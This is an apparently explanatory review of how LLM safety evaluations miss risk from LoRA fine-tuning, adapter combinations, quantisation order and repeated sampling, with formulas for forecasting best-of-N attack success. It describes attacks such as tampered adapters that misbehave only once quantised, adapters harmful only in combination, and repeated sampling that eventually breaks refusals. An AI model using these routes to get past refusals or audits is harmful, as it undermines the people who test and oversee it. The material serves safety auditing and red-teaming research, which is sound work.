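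A model's stated purpose was a poor guide to its safety score. Training for function calling, which teaches a model to operate other software, was associated with a lower score in both Llama models and a much higher one in the Qwen model. The Qwen model also refused far more harmless requests, so it had become more likely to refuse requests in general but was not clearly better at recognising harm.

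Someone had deliberately removed the abliterated model's tendency to refuse, yet its safety score fell by only 1.9 points. Either the removal had little effect on this small model, or the test is not very sensitive to lost refusals. Either way, differences of two or three points in the table deserve little weight.

### Studies that find little loss

Taraghi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on ordinary conversations. They compared LoRA with three other methods that train few parameters, and measured the share of 330 harmful requests that received a safe reply. Across 235 fine-tuned models, the share fell by an average of 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant. LoRA was among the safer methods. The larger drops tended to come from methods that leave the model's weights unchanged and train artificial tokens to put before each prompt.

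Gemma was the only one of the four with a significant average loss. Mistral's changes had a standard deviation of 14.8 points, so individual versions often ended up far from the average. Taraghi and colleagues had excluded 29 models that failed to run or had lost much of their ability to hold a conversation. This makes the safety scores easier to interpret, but the average describes only adapters that still work well.

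Two other papers report similar or better results for harmless data. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports harmfulness scores between 1.00 and 1.13 on AdvBench, a common list of harmful requests, for three models trained on ordinary Alpaca examples. A score of 1 means a clear refusal and 5 means explicit harmful help. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on harmless data with LoRA raised the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama from 82% to 95%.

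*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why studies disagree. The researchers trained LoRA adapters for four models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe questions after each of five passes through the data. Harmful replies generally became more common in the first one or two passes and less common later. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before and Qwen3-4B was safer. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was less safe on average.

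*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found a substantial loss in that small model. Several of the same researchers worked on both papers, but the earlier one counted how often a model complied, while the later one mainly counted replies that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labelled harmful. A model can comply with an unsafe request and still write something harmless. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues used both measures on Llama-3.2-1B after Alpaca training, compliance rose between the first and fifth training passes while harmfulness fell.

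The result also depended on the test questions. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one of the four question sets and less safe on another.

Some of the largest apparent safety losses were mistakes by the judge, Llama Guard. Adapters trained on ARC, a dataset of multiple-choice science questions, learned to answer with a single letter. The models then answered the safety questions with single letters too, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Harmful replies therefore seemed to rise from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3-8B.

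Training settings may explain some of the remaining disagreement. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found more harmful behaviour when the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was above 0.00005. That experiment used examples selected for their effect on safety. Taraghi and colleagues used rates of 0.00002 and 0.001 on ordinary conversations and found that training settings made little difference, although many of the models that failed to run had been trained at high rates.

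### Can developers preserve refusals during training?

Checking the training data for harmful content isn't sufficient. Wang and colleagues produced a dataset in which Llama Guard flagged nothing, yet models trained on it scored between 2.08 and 2.82 for harmfulness on AdvBench. One of these models refused ordinary instructions about as often as the original model did (3.5% against 3.0%), so normal use would probably not have revealed the change.

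Other methods modify the adapter. SafeLoRA compares the weights of an aligned model with those of its unaligned predecessor to estimate which directions of change matter for safety. If the adapter's change to a layer departs too far from those directions, SafeLoRA keeps only the part of the change that lies along them. It needs no further training.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA on Llama-3.1-8B after maths training:

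| Version | Maths accuracy | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |

The most accurate version of SafeLoRA kept nearly all the improvement in maths and roughly halved the harmful replies. The safest version lost most of that improvement and reduced harmful replies by a further 0.7 points. SafeLoRA did less well on Qwen3-8B with science questions, where the most accurate version gave 9.7% harmful replies, against 5.7% for ordinary LoRA.

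*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that a related method, SaLoRA, raised the small Llama's refusal rate to 99%, compared with 95% for ordinary LoRA. SaLoRA offered much less protection when 5% of the training examples were harmful. Attacks then succeeded 84% of the time on Llama and 88% on a Qwen model, compared with 94% to 96% with ordinary LoRA.

*SafeTuneBed* (2025) found a similar limit for another method, LISA. As the share of harmful training data grew, the attack success rate rose from 17% to 49% with LISA and from 13% to 62% with ordinary LoRA. LISA slowed the loss of safety, but it did slightly worse than no protection when the training data was harmless.

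Han and Takahashi propose a patch for models that others have already fine-tuned. They derive it once from the original chat model as a very small adapter, which an operator can load on any model from the same base. It raised the Llama group's safety scores by about 8.5 points, more than the group had lost. They measured this with fixed prompts and did not try jailbreaks optimised against the patched models. Because the patch is itself an adapter, using it creates another combination to test.

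### Several adapters at once

People often load adapters together, for example one for coding and one for a writing style. The usual method adds their changes:

W + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂

where each ΔW is one adapter's scaled product BA. The changes to the weights add up exactly, but the changes in behaviour need not, because each layer transforms the output of the one before.

Even if the adapters' effects on the model's logits did add up, testing each adapter alone could miss a problem. Suppose that, after a harmful request, the token that opens a refusal has a logit 2 units above the token that opens a compliant answer, and that each of two adapters cuts this lead by 1.5. If these are the only likely tokens, the probability of refusing at a temperature of 1 is 88% for the base model, 62% with either adapter and 27% with both. Under greedy decoding, the model refuses with either adapter alone but complies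 with both.

Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, measured several combinations on Llama-3-8B with plain harmful requests:

| Adapters loaded | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| Coding | 16.0% |
| Writing style | 0.9% |
| Maths | 1.6% |
| Coding and writing style | 16.4% |
| Coding and maths | 4.3% |

The coding adapter was an ordinary one, and loading it alone nearly tripled the attack success rate. The style and maths adapters both looked very safe when loaded alone. Adding the maths adapter removed the coding adapter's effect, but adding the style adapter did not, and the results for each adapter alone don't indicate this difference. The style and maths adapters are not typical, because Ding built them for an experiment on attacks and trained them partly on refusals. The table covers only one coding adapter, so it can't show how often harmless coding data has this effect.

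Adapters that are harmless alone can also be harmful together, as Ding demonstrates elsewhere in the paper.

The number of adapter combinations grows quickly. Twenty adapters give 190 pairs and 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets, including the base model with no adapters. Kadadekar's tests on small quantised models took roughly one GPU-hour per build. At that rate, testing every pair would take about eight days on one GPU, and testing every set would take about 120 years. Different scaling factors would multiply these numbers, so an auditor has to know which combinations the operator allows and choose among them.

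### Quantise first or merge first?

Adding an adapter and quantising the model give different results in a different order. Take a base weight of 0.37, an adapter that adds 0.10, and permitted values 0.25 apart:

| Build | Calculation | Weight used |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.37 + 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Base quantised, adapter then added | 0.25 + 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Adapter merged, sum then quantised | 0.47 rounded | 0.50 |

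The same two files produce three different builds. A full-precision test covers only the first. In the second, the base has its usual rounding error and the adapter keeps its exact value. In the third, the sum is rounded, which can enlarge or erase the adapter's contribution. Here the base weight alone would have rounded to 0.25, so an adapter that adds 0.10 moves the final weight by 0.25. An adapter that added only 0.003 would have no effect on this weight, since 0.373 still rounds to 0.25.

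An operator can also quantise the adapter separately, on its own grid. Developers often train an adapter on a base that is already quantised, as in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Such an adapter may have learned to compensate for that base's rounding errors, and it could behave differently on a full-precision base.

Li and colleagues kept ordinary published adapters at full precision, quantised their base models to 4 bits by five methods, and found uneven effects. A content-moderation adapter for Llama-3.1-8B wrongly passed 7.3% of one class of unsafe requests with its base at full precision, and between 6.7% and 10.0% with the quantised bases. An adapter for Mistral-7B that classifies the sentiment of financial texts had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 95.6% with its base at full precision. It scored between 93.9% and 95.8% with three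 of the quantisation methods, but only 79.2% with round-to-nearest and 78.7% with AWQ. A loss that large in a moderation adapter would be a serious safety problem.

Li and colleagues also show that someone can make an adapter that passes a full-precision test but misbehaves once the operator quantises the base. Testing the base, its quantised copy and the full-precision adapter separately therefore can't establish that the deployed system is safe. The auditor has to test the combined, quantised build, assembled in the same order and with the same software as the deployed system.

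They propose running such a test as a paired comparison. The auditor gives the same inputs to the adapter on the full-precision base and on the quantised base, and counts the cases that were right before quantisation and wrong after it. For each category of input, the rate of new errors is

new errors / number of inputs in the category

The auditor rejects the build if this rate exceeds a limit in any category. Errors that quantisation corrects do not offset new ones. In trials, the check rejected tampered adapters at least 99% of the time and ordinary ones at most 4%.

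If the limit is set too low, it would reject even builds like Kaya's null builds, in which up to a tenth of the safety labels changed. Li and colleagues allowed new errors on 12.5% of inputs for moderation and 50% for the other two tasks. These limits were strict enough to catch adapters that failed on most of their targets, but could miss a smaller loss of safety. Software could also check the answers in their tasks, whereas an open-ended reply to a harmful request needs a judge.

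### Can an auditor read the risk from the adapter's weights?

Inspecting an adapter's file takes much less work than generating and judging replies, and a hosting site could do it for every upload. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tested this kind of inspection on 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. Some came from ordinary training. For others, Paul used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the model prefer harmful or unhelpful replies. A simple classifier then used the size, shape and direction of each adapter's changes.

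The classifier separated the ordinary adapters from the altered ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00 (AUC measures ranking, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the test set contained only 11 adapters, and the ordinary ones had been trained by a different method from the altered ones, so the classifier could have succeeded partly by recognising the method. It also distinguished the two kinds of DPO adapter from each other, though, so the weights carried some information about the purpose of the training.

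The classifier failed completely on adapters made in a third way, without DPO, giving every one of them a lower risk score than every DPO adapter (AUC 0.00). Those adapters made the model produce incoherent text, so they are a poor substitute for a working harmful adapter. Still, the classifier isn't safe to use on files of unknown origin, because it rates broken adapters as the least suspicious.

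The risk score tracked actual behaviour less closely than the perfect classification suggests. Across 24 adapters, its rank correlation with harmful compliance was 0.72. Adapters trained towards harmful replies complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for ordinary adapters. Those trained towards unhelpful replies complied with 15.3%, although the classifier also flagged them as altered. A flagged adapter is therefore worth inspecting more closely but may not be dangerous.

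Other weight checks have done worse. Ding applied SafeLoRA's measure of safe directions to the adapters that were harmful only in combination. These adapters mostly scored between a benign adapter and a harmful one, with no clear gap. The overall size of the weight changes in Li and colleagues' tampered adapters differed by less than 1% from that in the untampered versions.

Han and Takahashi compared each fine-tuned model's refusal direction with the original's. The similarity was only weakly related to their overall measure of damage, which also covers cybersecurity misuse, wrongful refusals and general ability. Sushi-Coder's refusal direction barely changed, but its safety score fell by 13.5 points.

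Better detectors may be possible, especially for adapters from a known source and training method. But an adapter file doesn't record how an operator will quantise the base model, what scaling factor they will use or which other adapters they will load, so even a perfect detector that examined only the file would miss the effects of those choices.

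## What does a test with one reply per prompt miss?

One reply per prompt gives a fair estimate of the average chance of a harmful reply. But it doesn't show how that chance varies from request to request, even when an auditor tests exactly the weights and adapters that people use. This variation largely determines what a persistent attacker can get, because a user who gets a refusal can ask again, and a script can ask thousands of times.

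### How small chances add up

Suppose that every attempt at a request has the same chance p of producing a harmful reply, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one harmful reply in N attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)^N

because (1 − p)^N is the chance that all of them fail. With p = 1%, this comes to about 10% after 10 attempts, 60% after 90 and 95% after 300. ASR@N averages it over all the requests in a test, which suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the opposite rule and counts a jailbreak only if it succeeds in every repeat, which measures the reliability of an attack.

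The same arithmetic limits what a clean result can prove. If a tester tries one request 300 times and gets 300 refusals, the true chance of a harmful reply could still be about 1%, since a model with that chance would produce such a run 5% of the time. After N attempts without a harmful reply, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/N)

or roughly 3/N once N reaches about 30. The limit is 9.5% after 30 refusals and 0.1% after 3,000. After a single refusal it is 95%, so one reply is almost no evidence about an individual request.

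Most tests try many requests once each. If 300 different requests produce no harmful reply, the 1% limit applies only to the average rate across requests, not to each request. With an average of 1%, ASR@100 (the share of requests that get at least one harmful reply in 100 tries) would be 1% if 1% of requests always got a harmful reply and the rest never did, but 63% if every request had a 1% chance on each try.

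### Does temperature matter?

Published results on temperature seem to conflict. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found that varying the temperature from 0 to 1.6 only marginally changed the average success of its attacks. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) cites research by Huang and colleagues in which changing only the temperature and similar settings made aligned models produce many more harmful replies.

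Chouldechova and colleagues reran Huang and colleagues' experiment, the source of the 89% success rate based on 392 replies per request. They gave two Llama 2 chat models 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak. For each request they sampled 49 replies at each of 49 combinations of temperature, top-k and top-p, and later added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while ASR@49 climbed steadily as the temperature rose. The chance of a harmful reply fell for many requests but rose from almost zero to a small value for others. These changes cancelled out in the single-reply average, but 49 attempts are enough to get a harmful reply to many of the requests where the chance is small.

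An invented test of ten requests shows how large the effect can be:

| | Low temperature | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per reply, two weakly refused requests | 100% | 92% |
| Chance per reply, eight firmly refused requests | 0% | 2% |
| Average success rate for one reply | 20% | 20% |
| ASR@49 | 20% | 70% |

A test with one reply per prompt would correctly show that temperature has no effect on average here. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that a high temperature mainly helps an attacker who also draws many replies.

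That explains much of the conflict but not all of it, because the average sometimes changes with temperature too. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's single-reply rate rose more clearly with temperature than the larger model's did. One of the attacks in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* succeeded ten times as often at temperature 1 as at temperature 0. An average that stays flat in one model is therefore weak evidence about another, and it doesn't show that repeated attempts are harmless even for the same model.

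Repeating a plain request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison, unaltered, at a temperature of 2.0. After 50 replies to each, the success rate was 83%. In the original comparison, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on this model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and some of the 160 requests were harmless to begin with, so the 83% overstates the danger. The result is still a useful baseline, because developers of a new attack that makes 50 attempts per request need to show that it does better than asking the plain question 50 times.

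Raising the temperature further doesn't always help an attacker. Beyer and colleagues found that ASR@1000 for unaltered requests to Llama 3.1 8B peaked at a temperature of about 1.0, then fell sharply because the replies became incoherent. Chouldechova and colleagues found that success kept rising at higher temperatures, but they used the original experiment's classifier as judge. Huang and colleagues had already found that this classifier flagged replies made up entirely of special tokens as successful attacks, and had filtered such replies out. Some of the apparent successes at a temperature of 2.0 may have been less obvious nonsense.

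### Refusals that change from run to run

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often a model's decision to refuse or comply depends on the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random choices. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, at four temperatures with five seeds each. A judge labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

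Over all 20 replies, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model. The next table shows the share of requests whose label changed among the five replies at a single temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
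| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Average compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1.0, where 3.0% of replies complied fully. Larsen suspects that some replies at that temperature were too incoherent to count as compliance. An auditor who compared only the averages might have picked the highest temperature as the safest setting, although labels were generally least stable there.

Replies to the same request often differed even at temperature 0, where greedy decoding should give the same text every time. Llama 3.1 8B produced five identical texts for 73% of requests, and Qwen2.5 7B for only 18%. The likely cause is that GPUs add numbers in slightly different orders when they process several prompts together, and the tiny differences that result sometimes change which token has the highest score. Kaya got identical text from repeated runs of one model, so the variation depends on the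 software and hardware.

Some of the instability came from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 Qwen2.5 requests whose five replies were identical. The three-way labels also make the instability look worse than it is. Counting partial compliance as refusal lowers the average share of requests that change label from 25% to 11%. In an exploratory breakdown by topic, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable and none of the 15 about self-harm were, so much of the instability was in a category where the models may not have learned a clear rule.

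Larsen also calculated how often one reply matches the majority label of all the replies to the same request. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends at least three replies per prompt, and more at high temperatures. This is sensible for estimating a model's usual answer, but an attacker is looking for an unusual one. If a model refuses a request in 17 replies out of 20, its majority label is "refusal", but at that rate five attempts would produce at least one other answer 56% of the time.

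In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request (13%), at least one of the 20 replies complied fully. In half of these, the model took no more than about two attempts on average to comply, so they were mostly requests that it answered quite often. Twenty replies are too few to find rare failures, because a request with a 1% chance of a harmful reply on each attempt has only an 18% chance of producing one in 20 attempts.

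### More replies can change which model looks safer

Beyer and colleagues found that drawing repeated replies raises the attack success rate by different amounts for different models, so a test with one reply per prompt can rank models incorrectly. They ran five published attacks against four models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and drew many replies at a temperature of 0.7 to the prompts that each attack produced along the way. With the same total computation, drawing more replies raised the attack success rate by up to 37 percentage points.

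These are the results for GCG, the gradient-based attack, after 250 rounds of optimisation:

| Model | One reply | 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after starting to comply | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when each prompt gets one reply, but less safe when each gets 50. Chance is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap with one reply, but it could explain the eight-point gap with 50, so the safest conclusion is that Gemma's advantage disappears with 50 replies.

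The two defended models in the last rows give stronger evidence. With one reply per prompt, their failure rates are 4% and 2%, a difference too small for a test of 100 requests to detect. With 50 replies, the model trained to recover after starting to comply fails on about half the requests. The model with circuit breakers, which disrupt the internal states behind harmful replies, fails on about a tenth.

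False alarms probably account for some of these rises, because they build up as a test collects more replies. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with 100 replies per request, the success rate was twice as high under keyword matching as under a model judge. Beyer and colleagues used a StrongREJECT judge, and in Schwinn and colleagues' study, people rejected most of the flags from that kind of judge. The absolute figures in the table may therefore be far too high. False alarms are less likely to explain the whole gap between the two defended models, though a judge can make more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's.

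Repetition also explains part of an attack's apparent effectiveness. Many attacks revise a prompt over several rounds and try each version, so their success rate would rise even if the revisions achieved nothing. Beyer and colleagues tested the prompts from each round separately. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, produced prompts that consistently worked better than the first one. GCG's improvement came almost entirely from fewer refusals. Once the model had stopped refusing, later prompts were no more likely than earlier ones to produce a severely harmful answer.

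### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Testing every request thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the result from a smaller test by modelling how an attack's chance of success varies between requests.

Let θ be the chance that one attempt at a given request succeeds. Feng and colleagues assume that θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The density at θ is proportional to

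θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1)

and the average is α / (α + β). If α is below 1, the curve piles up near zero, which means that the model refuses many requests almost every time.

A request survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Multiplying the density by this probability only raises the second exponent from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the average over all requests has an exact formula:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

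The gamma function Γ extends factorials to fractions (for a whole number n, Γ(n) is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1). As N grows, the ratio in the second pair of brackets approaches N^(−α), which gives

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. These values don't describe a particular model, but they show why variation between requests matters. The table compares them with a model that has the same average and an identical chance for every request:

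| Attempts per request | Chances vary (α = 0.4, β = 4) | Same 9% chance for every request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99.9% |

With one reply per prompt, the two models are indistinguishable. After 100 attempts per request, almost all the requests are broken in one model, but a quarter are still unbroken in the model whose chances vary. In that model, each further tenfold increase in attempts divides the unbroken share by 10^0.4, or about 2.5, so breaking 95% of the requests would take about 6,600 attempts per request.

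The table uses the exact formula. The approximation is close at 100 attempts (73%) but useless at one attempt, where it gives a negative success rate. It shows that a larger α makes the unbroken share fall faster. One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the formulas are correct.

To apply the method, a tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes and finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. The version that worked best in most settings then starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only α to extend it:

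ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

If a test measured 74% after 100 attempts and the fitted α was 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts would be 1 − 0.26 × 0.398, or about 90%.

The obvious alternative is to estimate the chance of at least one success in N replies as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the request's observed success rate. This wrongly treats requests with no successes in the small test as unbreakable. Many of them have perhaps a one in 500 chance of success per reply and would succeed in a longer test.

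### How good are the forecasts?

Feng and colleagues tried three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini, with two judges, for a total of 12 combinations. They made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests, gave the forecasting method only 100 attempts per request, and used it to forecast ASR@1000.

The paper's abstract and main table give an average error of 1.66 percentage points for the new method and 12.04 for the obvious alternative. These are the values to use, because the table's 12 rows do average to them. The introduction instead gives 1.25 for the new method, and a passage about a figure gives 1.8 and 9.4 for what appears to be the same comparison. The new method's largest single error was about six points, when it forecast 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%.

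Statistical checks found that the Beta distribution fitted nine of the 12 combinations acceptably. The poor fits tended to have too many requests that almost always or almost never succeeded for the distribution to match. Forecasts for those combinations were still within about 2.3 points of the "true" rates, except the one that was six points out. The "true" rates came from the same automatic judges as the forecasts, so the experiment tests whether the method can extend a curve, not whether the replies were harmful.

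In the same experiment, the ranking of two attacks changed with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, an attack that generates text to add to the request succeeded more often on the first attempt than one that randomly scrambles letters and capitals. The scrambling attack was ahead by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, scrambling had succeeded on 93% of requests and added text on 75%. A developer who had tested each attack once per request would have prioritised the one that succeeds less often over many attempts.

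A test of about 800 attempts can give useful forecasts. Ten attempts at each of 80 requests gave an average error of 3.0 points, and five attempts at each of 159 requests gave 3.4. The fitted values of α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, depending on the attack, the model and the judge, so a tester has to refit α whenever one of these changes. Feng and colleagues did not test the most expensive frontier models.

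### The objection to a fixed law

Feng and colleagues' formula predicts that the share of requests not yet broken eventually follows a power law, falling by the same factor with every tenfold increase in attempts. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that no such fixed factor exists. Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of up to 400 harmful requests, mostly by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. The exponent, which should settle at α, rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts and showed no sign of settling. This continued rise is the evidence against a power law, since Feng and colleagues' exact formula also predicts some rise over the first few attempts.

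Biroli explains this by assuming that the logarithm of θ follows a bell curve. Extremely resistant requests are then rarer than a Beta distribution implies, and the unbroken share falls faster and faster. Both methods used data from up to 100 attempts to forecast the unbroken share at up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, Biroli's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta method's by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

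These factors often matter little in practice. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and by then fewer than one request in a thousand remained unbroken. A twofold error in that share changes the success rate by a tenth of a percentage point or less. For forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000, the errors Feng and colleagues measured are small enough for most audits. The objection matters more for longer forecasts on resistant models, where a fixed exponent would tend to underestimate the attacker. Feng and colleagues report that their own errors were more often underestimates.

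Biroli's main judge, Granite Guardian, often flagged harmless replies. In a human check of 500 replies, only 14% of those it had flagged on the smaller Qwen model were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench classifier. Biroli repeated the forecasts with the HarmBench labels, and again counting only replies that both judges had flagged. The new method did better than the Beta method both times. This supports the shape of the curve, but the success rates depend heavily on the judge.

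A real test set also has a hardest request, unlike a smooth distribution of difficulty. Once attacks have succeeded on every other request, only this one remains. The chance that it survives N attempts is (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and this falls much faster than a power law. Other researchers had reported that the success rate switches to faster growth after many attempts, and treated the switch as a property of the model. In Biroli's data, the switch came later when the test contained more requests, so the limited number of requests is the more likely cause.

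The model also describes the effect of temperature. It gives the chance that one attempt succeeds as

p = exp(−a − h/T)

where a is a barrier that temperature doesn't affect and h is one that matters less as T rises. Take a prompt with a 1% chance at a temperature of 1 and the average a that Biroli fitted for Qwen2.5-7B, which is 2.14. At a temperature of 0.5 its chance would be 0.085%. One hundred attempts would succeed 63% of the time at the higher temperature and 8% at the lower one. The formula predicted results at four other temperatures well, but under it the chance can only rise with temperature. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the chance fall for many requests, so it can't be a complete account.

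### Requests that may never break

Both distributions imply that every request gives way eventually. Some may not, for example because a filter blocks them every time. Feng and colleagues allow for this by adding a share π of unbreakable requests:

ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) × [1 − (Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)) × N^(−α)]

The success rate then levels off at 1 − π instead of 100%.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) plots curves of this kind for Llama 2 7B and for versions with extra safety training, using up to 7,200 random variations of each request. The rate reached 98% on the original model. On one hardened version it rose from 41% after 1,200 attempts to 58% after 6,000 and then stopped rising, and on another it went from 17% to 22%. With the paper's own method, the rate was 14% after 7,200 attempts.

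The plain Beta formula's forecast always heads towards 100%, so it could badly overstate the long-run risk for such models. The remaining requests may still be breakable despite the flat stretch. By the 3/N rule, 7,200 failed attempts at a request still allow a success chance of about 0.04% per attempt, and a different attack might do better immediately.

### When repeated attempts are not really repeated

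If a tester has stored M replies to a request and k of them are harmful, ASR@N needs no assumption about distributions as long as N is no larger than M. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, calculate the chance that a random selection of N stored replies includes at least one harmful one:

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

Here C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. With two harmful replies out of 100, the chance that ten attempts include at least one is 19.1%. Averaging this chance over requests gives ASR@N for every N up to 100 from a single set of replies.

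The formula assumes that the replies come from different attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that some of theirs did not. One of their attacks always produced the same prompt for a given request, and the target model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The 100 replies differed only through small numerical effects in the serving software, so they amounted to one attempt copied 100 times. Each reply looked normal when read alone. The researchers raised the temperature to 1.0 and reran the whole experiment.

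They recommend counting the distinct replies to each request, dividing by the number of attempts, and taking the median over requests. In their corrected experiment, the result was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low value needs an explanation but isn't always a fault, because a filter that blocks a request may return the same standard refusal every time.

Replies to the same wording all test whatever weakness that wording exposes, whereas a new wording may expose another. In Biroli's experiments, the benefit of drawing more replies to the same wording eventually tailed off. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that near-copies of a prompt, independent variations and attacks that adapt to earlier replies all produce different curves of attack success against number of attempts. An ASR@100 figure therefore depends on how the 100 attempts were made, as well as on the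 model and the judge.

Repeated attempts also change how defences compare. Zhang and colleagues tested two defences on Gemma-2-9B, making 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. The first, which has the model assess a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of attempts. The second, a separate classifier that screens requests, stopped 95.6%, so it let through about 20 times as many. Yet over the 100 attempts, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 12 of the 100 requests with self-assessment and to 10 with the classifier, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

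The distribution of failures across requests explains this. The self-assessing model's 20 or so harmful replies came from 12 requests, most of which it refused nearly every time. The classifier's roughly 440 failures came from just 10 requests that got past it repeatedly. An attacker with 100 attempts needs only one to succeed, so a request that fails once is as useful to them as one that fails 44 times.

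## Do quantisation, adapters and sampling settings make each other worse?

They can, but in the largest experiment on the question, quantisation and a higher temperature seldom did more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. That experiment included no adapters, and no published study appears to vary all three at once.

Two settings interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Settings sometimes interact, so an auditor can't always test each change separately and add up the results. For example, a quantised copy can pass a test with greedy decoding, and the original can pass with sampling, but the quantised copy can still fail when an operator samples from it.

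### Two changes that look safe separately

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that after some harmful request only two first tokens are likely, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a compliant answer. If the refusing token's logit is higher by a gap g, the softmax formula gives the chance of complying as

1 / (1 + exp(g / T))

At full precision the gap is 3, and rounding happens to cut it to 1:

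| Sampling setting | Full precision (gap 3) | Quantised (gap 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.2% | 11.9% |
| Temperature 1 | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0% | 26.9% |

Quantisation alone changes nothing under greedy decoding, and sampling alone raises compliance to 4.7%. A measure of the interaction is

(change from both) − (change from quantisation alone) − (change from sampling alone)

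which at temperature 1 is 26.9 − 0 − 4.7, or about 22 percentage points. Top-p sampling makes the contrast sharper. At full precision the refusing token has 95.3% of the probability, so a cut-off of 0.95 removes the compliant one. After rounding, the refusing token has only 73.1%, and both stay in.

The interaction can also be negative. If rounding moves the gap from 0.5 to −0.5, greedy decoding switches from always refusing to always complying. At temperature 1, compliance rises only from 38% to 62%, because sampling still sometimes picks the refusal, which is now less likely than compliance.

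In experiments on reasoning tasks, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ReQAT*, rounded weights, activations and the key-value cache to 4-bit floating-point numbers. Where the original model was confident, the 4-bit version almost always kept the same top token but gave noticeably more probability to the others. This change would show up under sampling but mostly not under greedy decoding, which always picks the top token.

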